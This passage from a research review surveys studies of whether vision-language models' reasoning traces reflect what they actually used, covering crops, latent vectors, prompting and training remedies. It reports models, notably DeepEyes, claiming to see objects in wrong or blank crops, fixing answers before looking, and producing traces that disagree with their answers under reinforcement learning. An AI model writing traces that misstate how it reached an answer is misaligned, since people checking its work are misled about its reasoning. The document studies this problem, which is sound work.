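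The name "calling without looking" is also too strong. A crop that strongly pushes the model towards a wrong option has a negative VEG, so a run with only such crops falls into this group even though the model responded to what it saw. Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers include cases like this, and across its wrong-answer runs, even the most helpful crop in each run averaged a VEG of −0.43.

The group also includes runs in which the model was already confident of the correct answer and zoomed in to check. Such a check can be worthwhile even if it changes nothing. Testing whether the model would have changed its answer requires a crop that contradicts it, such as one showing the dog with a blue collar, rather than an irrelevant crop.

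### Answers settled before the first crop

In some traces, the model states its answer before it zooms in. When asked for the colour of a cart, DeepEyes wrote that the cart was green, that it could see a green body and green handles, and that the correct option was therefore D. It then requested a closer look. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Yu Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on V*. A judge model read the reasoning before the first zoom request, decided whether it stated or clearly implied an answer, and then checked whether the final answer was the same.

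| Model | Answer before the first crop | Of these, final answer the same |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 88.0% | 95.2% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 21.8% | 96.8% |
| FaithTWI | 20.4% | 89.5% |
| CodeV | 8.2% | 100.0% |

DeepEyes's answer was already fixed before the first crop in 83.7% of cases (both columns combined). The researchers trained their own model, FaithTWI, on questions where a correct crop helps. Another team trained CodeV with rewards for cropping the right region.

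A low rate in the first column doesn't mean that the model was undecided. It could favour an option internally without writing it down. DeepEyes's early answers are also compatible with a real check, in which it nearly always found that it had been right. But another of the researchers' tests makes this unlikely. They replaced the first crop with either a view of the object in question or a random part of the photo without it, and recorded whether the model then claimed to see the object:

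| Model | Claimed to see it in a wrong crop | Denied seeing it in a correct crop |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTWI | 2.2% | 8.7% |

DeepEyes reported seeing the object almost regardless of what the tool returned, including in 98% of plain black images. CodeV usually requested another crop after a wrong one, but it also rejected most of the correct ones, so these requests don't show that it was checking carefully. In a sample of replaced crops, the judge's labels matched human labels 95.6% of the time.

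DeepEyes gave the crop only 0.7% of its attention while writing its next response, compared with 7.7% for FaithTWI. This fits the other results but adds little to them, because an attention share depends partly on how many tokens the crop contains, and DeepEyes tends to crop very small regions.

The early answers also cast doubt on the large rise that Wang and colleagues found when DeepEyes received a random crop. If the model had usually stated its answer by then, the gap should already have been large in most runs, but it was above 0.95 in only 37% of calls. The measurement may explain this, since it forces an answer where DeepEyes would normally write a request. If so, much of the 0.359 rise may reflect a return to the usual format rather than the influence of requesting a crop. VEG isn't affected, because the first measurement cancels out.

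When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training, the model's accuracy on V* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. The rate at which it falsely claimed to see the object in a wrong crop also rose, from 51.7% to 100%. The researchers suggest that the model learned to answer most training questions from the full photo, so nothing in its training required it to describe the crops correctly.

### Training without the crops

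A model that can manage without its crops might also learn to use the tool without ever receiving one. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* with a method called TextCall. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 65,000 worked examples of tool use. One copy received the crops as usual. The other wrote the same kind of requests but, in both training and testing, received only a short note that the image had been skipped.

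| Model | V* | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with crops | 78.5% | 69.8% |
| Trained with TextCall | 78.0% | 71.2% |
| Untrained, answering directly | 80.6% | 73.9% |

The two trained models' scores on V* differ by one question, and TextCall did slightly better on average. Shao and colleagues conclude that most of the gain from visual tools comes from the text of the request, because it specifies where to look and what to look for.

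The last row makes this conclusion hard to accept for these benchmarks. The untrained model did better on V* than either trained model when it simply answered the question. Its average, calculated from its six reported scores, was also higher. The model trained with crops did worse than this on all six benchmarks, and TextCall on five. Training did bring a large improvement over the untrained model's attempts to use tools, which scored only 62.8% on V*. But that mostly shows that the model had learned to work with the tool. (On CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts that isn't among the six, both trained models did score far above the untrained one.)

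The original photo also remained in the input, so TextCall removed only the crops. Because the two copies were trained differently, their similar scores don't show that the first copy didn't use its crops. It may have learned to rely on them while the other learned to answer without them.

In a further test, Gemini 3 Flash answered questions from 1,000 training examples. It got 51.2% right from the question alone, 73.5% when it also had the image, and 73.1% when it had the text of the request and the reasoning before it instead of the image. The researchers take this as evidence that the text can replace the image. However, whatever wrote the text could see the original photo, so the text may describe the relevant detail or even imply the answer, as DeepEyes's reasoning often does. The study covers one base model, one set of training examples and one training run for each condition.

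### The verdict for each model

The evidence is most consistent for DeepEyes. It gains nothing from the tool on V*, does equally well with wrong crops, and usually has its answer before it crops. On questions like these, its crops contribute almost nothing to its answers.

The content of the crops clearly affected Pixel-Reasoner's answers on MME-RealWorld-Lite, a set of questions about practical scenes, even though it had made little difference on V*. Tools raised the model's accuracy on MME-RealWorld-Lite from 54.4% to 64.4%, and wrong crops lowered it to 49.3%.

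The two Qwen3-VL models respond to their crops. Cropping helps the 8-billion-parameter version a good deal when it is uncertain, but is mostly redundant on easy questions. Mini-o3 also uses what it sees. Tools raised its score by 21.3 points on VisualProbe, a harder test of visual search, but it does poorly when the tool keeps returning the wrong region.

FaithTWI usually reports correctly whether an object is in the crop. On HR-Bench 8K, it scored 77.3% with tools and 71.5% without. CodeV gained only 3 points from tools on V*, and its reports about its crops are too unreliable to serve as an explanation. Thyme made too few calls on V* to judge.

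All of these models are open, but nobody outside OpenAI can swap the crops that a model such as o3 receives, so it is unknown which of the open models it resembles. The tests cover only cropping and zooming, and a tool that reads text or draws on the image could give different results.

### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some recent models go through intermediate visual steps that nobody can read. At certain points, the model stops producing words and feeds its internal state, a vector, back in as the next input. It usually does this for a fixed number of steps, then returns to text. Developers typically train these vectors to resemble an encoded helper image, such as a crop of the relevant region. They hope the model will learn to represent the crop internally without calling a tool.

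In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested whether four of these models (LVR, LanteRn, Monet and ILVR) need their hidden vectors. They replaced the vectors with zeros, with random noise or with an encoded piece of an unrelated image, or skipped them. For every model on both V* and BLINK (another test of visual perception), at least one of these changes left accuracy within 2 points of normal.

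If even one kind of replacement leaves accuracy unchanged, the model can reach its usual accuracy without the information in its vectors. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. On a third dataset, one version of Monet fell from 76% to 41% when the researchers replaced its vectors with zeros, but it scored 78% when they skipped the vectors. The zeros seem to have disrupted the model in some way other than by removing information.

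In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, You Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion. When they set all of Monet's hidden vectors to the same value for every question, its accuracy rose by 0.5 points on V* and fell by 1.0 on HR-Bench 4K. The vectors had already been nearly alike, even for very different images and tasks. They also wrote 30 new questions about the regions that the vectors were supposed to represent. Monet got 23 right with the original images, but with only the vectors it did worse than a model guessing from the text.

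The parts of a hidden step can also matter separately. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) distinguishes the vectors from the markers that open and close them, and finds that some training methods make a model depend strongly on these markers. A researcher who removed the whole step from such a model could mistake the effect of losing the markers for the effect of losing a mental image.

*Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) points to the same difficulty as with crops. The model can still draw on the original image when it answers, so the vectors may contain useful information that it doesn't need. Viveiros and colleagues tested this explanation by retraining LanteRn on photos in which they had masked the relevant region. The helper image still showed that region, so only the hidden vectors could supply the missing detail. They then gave the model different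 vectors at the time of the test:

| Vectors supplied | Trained and tested on full photos | Trained and tested on masked photos |
|---|---|---|
| From the correct region | 79% | 75% |
| From an unrelated image | 78% | 61% |
| Random noise | 79% | 59% |

The correct vectors raised accuracy by 14 to 16 points when the photos were masked, but which vectors the model received made no difference when it had the full photos. Models can therefore learn to use hidden visual information when they have no easier source.

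A model that can use that information may still fail to produce it. The researchers also trained LanteRn on puzzles about rotating Tetris-like shapes, where the helper image showed the rotation. It scored 86% when they supplied the correct vectors but only 33% with the vectors it generated itself, compared with 25% for guessing. A zoom tool returns real pixels from the requested region, but a model that generates its own hidden image can get the image wrong, and a reader can't detect the error from the trace.

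## Can prompting or training make the reasoning more faithful?

Researchers have tried to improve reasoning traces by changing the prompt, intervening while the model writes, and changing how it is trained. Most of these methods improve something measurable, but "more faithful" can mean that a trace mentions more cues, makes fewer false statements about the image, contains more useful crops, or agrees more often with the answer. A method that improves one of these can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

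### Asking for evidence and disclosure

The easiest remedy is to ask for a better explanation. Rahimiakbar and colleagues compared an ordinary request for reasoning with one that also asked the model to give visual evidence and acknowledge any cues, using the same scenes for both.

On 40 polygon scenes with misleading cues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the wrong option the cue supported 39 times with either prompt. It did not mention a cue in 6 of those errors with the ordinary prompt, and in none with the new prompt. The added disclosure has some value even though the answers did not improve, because a reader who sees the cue mentioned can be more suspicious of the answer.

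When the same prompt asked the model to name cues in 65 recoloured photos, errors rose from 54 to 62, and the number of errors in which the model named a cue fell from 7 or 8 to 2. Across 12 comparisons covering several models and tasks, errors rose in seven, fell in three and stayed the same in two. Errors in which the model mentioned no cue rose in five, fell in four and stayed the same in three.

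Asking for evidence may encourage a model to describe the image in a way that supports the option it already favours. The experiment can't confirm this, because the prompt asked for both evidence and acknowledgment.

### Correcting false statements along the way

Uppaal and colleagues leave the model's weights alone and correct its trace while it is writing:

1. The model writes its reasoning.
2. A second model, the detector, looks for the first perception step that doesn't match the image.
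3. The original model rewrites that step, with a prompt that tells it the step was wrong. It gets up to three attempts.
4. The model continues from the rewritten step, and the detector checks the new text.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the detector, the share of perception steps that were false fell for every model and benchmark tested:

| Model | Benchmark | False steps, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
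|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | 8.4% → 1.7% | 35.0% → 39.7% |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro | 13.4% → 4.8% | 78.7% → 82.8% |
| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | 22.0% → 7.9% | 55.3% → 64.3% |
| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | 8.2% → 1.4% | 41.3% → 41.7% |
| MM-Eureka | MMVP | 6.9% → 3.1% | 30.7% → 37.3% |
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | 11.8% → 2.3% | 50.7% → 47.7% |

Accuracy usually rose as well. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that better grounding improves the model's overall performance, though another of their results casts doubt on this.

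When Qwen2.5-VL-72B was the detector for ThinkLite-VL on MMVP, false steps fell almost as far, to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped to 32.0%, below the 35.0% ThinkLite-VL reached without correction. Making the descriptions more accurate therefore doesn't reliably improve the answers.

Claude may have helped in a different way, by revealing part of the answer. Suppose the question is whether a dog faces left or right, and the model writes that it faces left. If a detector rejects this statement, "right" is the only option left. A detector that reads images better would reveal more of this information.

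The method also often fails to produce a step that passes its own detector, which the averages don't show. Of 5,532 steps sent back, the detector still classified 2,217 as wrong after three attempts, and the procedure keeps the last attempt anyway. The paper says in one place that over 90% of false steps are corrected within three attempts, but these counts give 60%.

### Pushing the model towards the image

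SAGE, the repair method that Lv and colleagues propose, changes the model's internal computation at the time of answering. It has three parts:

- It raises the attention on visual tokens and lowers the attention on the system prompt, by 10% each in early layers. In later layers, it adjusts the boost according to how fast attention to the image is fading.
- It compares what attention adds to the internal state with what the position-by-position networks add. When the two differ a lot, it multiplies the networks' contribution by 0.9.
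- It runs the model a second time with the most relevant part of the image hidden, and favours words that depend on that part.

For the last part, let $L_{\text{main}}$ be a word's score with the full image and $L_{\text{aux}}$ its score with the region hidden. The new score is

$$L_{\text{final}} = L_{\text{main}} + 0.5 \times \max(0,\ L_{\text{main}} - L_{\text{aux}})$$

If "red" scores 4 with the region visible and 2 with it hidden, its score rises to 5. A word that scores 4 either way stays at 4.

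SAGE raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's reasoning score by about 4 points, more than any of the five other methods tested. The score is the share of the model's claims that match a real difference. One of the other methods, in which the model criticises and revises its own output, lowered the score by almost 2 points.

SAGE also raised a consistency score from 38.2% to 43.8%. This score compares the differences the model lists when asked whether the pictures are the same with those it lists when asked whether they are different. Two claims too vague to compare still get half a point, so the score can rise without the reasoning becoming clearer.

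Lv and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy in two older models. On MME, a set of perception tests with a maximum score of 2,000, Qwen2-VL-7B's score rose from 1,598 to 1,703 and LLaVA-1.5-7B's from 1,279 to 1,521. SAGE therefore seems to improve perception, and its last part makes the wording depend more on the image by design. But about two-thirds of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's claims about the differences were still wrong.

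### Why a reward for cropping isn't enough

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at each question, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. Zujing Liu and colleagues argue that the usual rewards for thinking with images explain why models such as DeepEyes neglect their crops. These rewards depend on whether the answer is correct and whether the trace contains a crop, but not on what the crop shows.

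A model asked the colour of a dog's collar might crop the collar and answer "red". On another attempt, it might crop an empty stretch of pavement, work out the colour from the full photo and also answer "red". When the question is this easy, both attempts earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the one that crops the collar.

Liu and colleagues' remedy adds two terms to the reward. The sufficiency term $r_s$ is 1 if a judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, can answer the question correctly from the crops and their coordinates alone, and 0 otherwise. The minimality term $r_m$ favours small crops. It divides the average number of crop tokens across all attempts at the question by the number in this attempt. The total reward is

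$$r = r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{format}} + 0.5\, r_s\, r_m$$

If the attempts use 600 crop tokens on average and this one uses 400, then $r_m$ is 1.5 and a sufficient crop earns a bonus of 0.75. An insufficient crop earns no bonus, however few tokens it uses.

The researchers trained the same starting model with four different rewards. On V*, with GPT-4o judging the crops, the results were:

| Reward | Crops support the answer | Crops are sufficient | Total crop area, as a share of the photo |
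|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer and format | 20.0% | 28.8% | 15% |
| Pixel-Reasoner's reward, with a bonus for cropping | 3.7% | 7.9% | 8% |
| Sufficiency without minimality | 25.7% | 58.1% | 199% |
| Sufficiency and minimality | 61.3% | 75.9% | 4% |

The bonus for cropping produced the least useful crops, which strongly supports the researchers' explanation. The third row shows why they needed the minimality term. Without it, the model learned to request the entire photo twice, which satisfied the judge but didn't show a reader where to look.

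The model trained with both terms had much better crops on V* than the published Pixel-Reasoner. Sufficiency rose from 41.0% to 75.9%, and accuracy rose from 85.9% to 91.1%. On HR-Bench 8K, sufficiency rose from 34.0% to 44.7% and accuracy from 69.9% to 71.3%. That improvement in sufficiency came entirely from questions about a single object. On questions about several objects, sufficiency fell from 26.3% to 24.2%.

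### Training on questions that need a closer look

Yu Zhao and colleagues blame the training questions instead of the reward, since DeepEyes seems to have learned to answer most of them from the full photo. To train FaithTWI, they therefore kept checking which questions the current model still needed help with. They had it answer each question from the full photo $I$ alone and again with the correct crop $V^+$ supplied, and kept the question only if

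$$\text{accuracy}(I, V^+) - \text{accuracy}(I) \geq \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a minimum improvement. Only 22.6% of the questions checked passed.

They also gave a small bonus for correct answers without a crop, but only on questions the model could already answer reliably. Without it, a model that crops out of habit might rarely answer from the full photo alone, which would obscure how well it can do so and distort the selection. The new questions were about tiny objects, and the researchers made some unanswerable by hiding the relevant detail.

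Before this stage, the model learned from 1,000 worked examples. In these, the reasoning after each crop described what the crop showed, including whether the object in question was visible. In some examples, the first crop missed the object and a second attempt followed.

FaithTWI reached 90.1% on V* and 77.3% on HR-Bench 8K, compared with 78.5% and 67.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from. It also reported correctly whether the object was in a replaced crop 94.5% of the time. The researchers then left out parts of the method:

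| Version | Claimed to see the object in a wrong crop | Correct about the crop | Accuracy on HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.2% | 94.5% | 77.3% |
| No bonus for answering without a crop | 4.9% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| No selection and no bonus | 7.4% | 91.9% | 71.9% |
| No unanswerable questions | 3.7% | 91.5% | 74.6% |
| No worked examples | 96.3% | 51.9% | 73.3% |

Selection and the bonus clearly improved accuracy, but they added less than 3 points to how often the model described its crops correctly. The worked examples made far more difference. Without them, the model wrote that the object was visible in almost every wrong crop, even though it was trained on questions where a correct crop helps.

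The worked examples supervise the reasoning directly and teach the behaviour that the test measures, which is a problem for the paper's conclusion that faithfulness can come from the right data "without directly supervising the reasoning process". The model is right about a crop 94.5% of the time, which it couldn't be without looking at the crop, so it learned more than what wording to use. But there is only weak evidence that needless crops in the training data cause false claims about crops.

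### Agreement between trace and answer

A reward for correct answers can also weaken the link between the trace and the answer. Rosie Zhao and colleagues followed vision-language models through reinforcement learning and found that as accuracy rose, the answers agreed less often with the reasoning before them. A model earns the full reward for a correct answer even if its reasoning reached a different option, as SpaceR's did with the apples, so the training does not discourage the mismatch.

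The researchers tried two remedies. They added examples with misleading text to the training data, which made the models more robust to such text but didn't stop the decline in agreement. They also rewarded agreement directly, which restored it. When they combined the two, training became unstable, the model could settle on a shortcut, and robustness improved little.

Rosie Zhao and colleagues state that by faithfulness they mean only this agreement, not whether the trace reflects the model's internal process. The distinction matters more once training rewards agreement, because it then also rewards traces written to justify an answer.

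Reinforcement learning also has mixed effects across properties. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that a group of models they class as trained with reinforcement learning mentioned planted cues more often than other models did.

### When similar judges correct and score

Several of these methods use one model to improve the reasoning traces and a similar one to measure the improvement. In Uppaal and colleagues' main experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet finds the false steps and Claude 4 Sonnet counts how many remain. Claude 4 Sonnet's judgments agree far more with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's than with people's.

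Suppose that 10 of 100 statements are false and both judges overlook the same 2. Before the correction, the second judge reports an error rate of 8%. If the model rewrites every statement that the first judge rejects until it is true, the real rate falls from 10% to 2%, but the second judge reports zero. It is reassuring that Claude 4 Sonnet still counted far fewer false steps when the detector was Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model from another company. The human ratings in the paper cover the original traces, so they can't show how many errors the rewritten ones contain.

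Liu and colleagues used different models for the reward and the score, but both answered the same question, whether the crops are enough to answer from. They therefore repeated the scoring on V* with Gemini 3.1 Pro and labelled the crops themselves. The table shows how often each judge found the crops sufficient:

| Judge | Pixel-Reasoner, all questions | New model, all questions | Pixel-Reasoner, two objects | New model, two objects |
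|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.0% | 75.9% | 34.7% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% | 70.2% | 31.9% | 36.8% |
| People | 43.7% | 71.7% | 30.6% | 38.2% |

The crops improved a great deal overall in all three sets of scores. On questions about the relative position of two objects, GPT-4o's scores rose by 21 points, while human scores rose by 8 and Gemini's by 5. A reader with only GPT-4o's scores would have thought the method largely worked on these questions too.

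FaithTWI's judge, Qwen-Flash-Next, also wrote the reasoning in the worked examples. This is less of a problem than it could be because the researchers knew what each replaced crop contained, so the judge only had to decide what the model claimed to see. Four people who didn't know which model had written each response found that FaithTWI was right on 90.5% of a sample of replaced crops, matching the judge's figure. But they found false claims in 6.9% of the wrong crops, where the judge had found none.

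### Better evidence or a truer report?

A crop that clearly shows a red collar lets a reader confirm the answer "red", whether or not the model used the crop. This is useful, especially in medicine or other settings where someone has to check the answer. But if the model took the colour from the full photo, the crop misrepresents how it reached the answer and won't help anyone predict when the model will fail.

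Telling the two apart requires an intervention, preferably one that played no part in the training. Liu and colleagues have the clearest such test. Their reward never involved swapped crops, so they could test the new model with the same swap that had shown that DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner neglected crops. On V*, wrong crops lowered the new model's accuracy by 3.7 points, compared with 1.6 for Pixel-Reasoner. The 3.7-point drop is statistically clear and represents seven of 191 questions, all of which went from right to wrong. The average changes on HR-Bench 4K and 8K, of 0.6 and 1.7 points, are not statistically clear, and neither are the changes on V* when the researchers used random noise or masked the relevant object.

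So the share of sufficient crops nearly doubled, but the answers depended on the crops only slightly more than before, and the new model could still answer most questions without them. The answers still depended much more on the text of the reasoning. Inserting a mistake into that text lowered the new model's accuracy on V* by 17.8 points, more than twice the drop for Pixel-Reasoner.

Replacing the crops in FaithTWI's test is also an intervention, but a less independent one, because the worked examples had included crops that missed the object. The test scores only the model's first response after the crop, so, as Yu Zhao and colleagues note, it doesn't measure the crop's effect on the final answer. FaithTWI's accuracy on HR-Bench 8K is 6 points higher with the tool than without it, which is better evidence of that effect.

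A model trained directly to depend on its evidence would still need a separate test. If it were rewarded for changing its answer whenever its crop was replaced with noise, it could learn to recognise noise and still ignore ordinary crops. Such training may also carry over very little. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy's video models had been trained to depend on their reasoning steps, but on real videos they barely needed the regions they cited.
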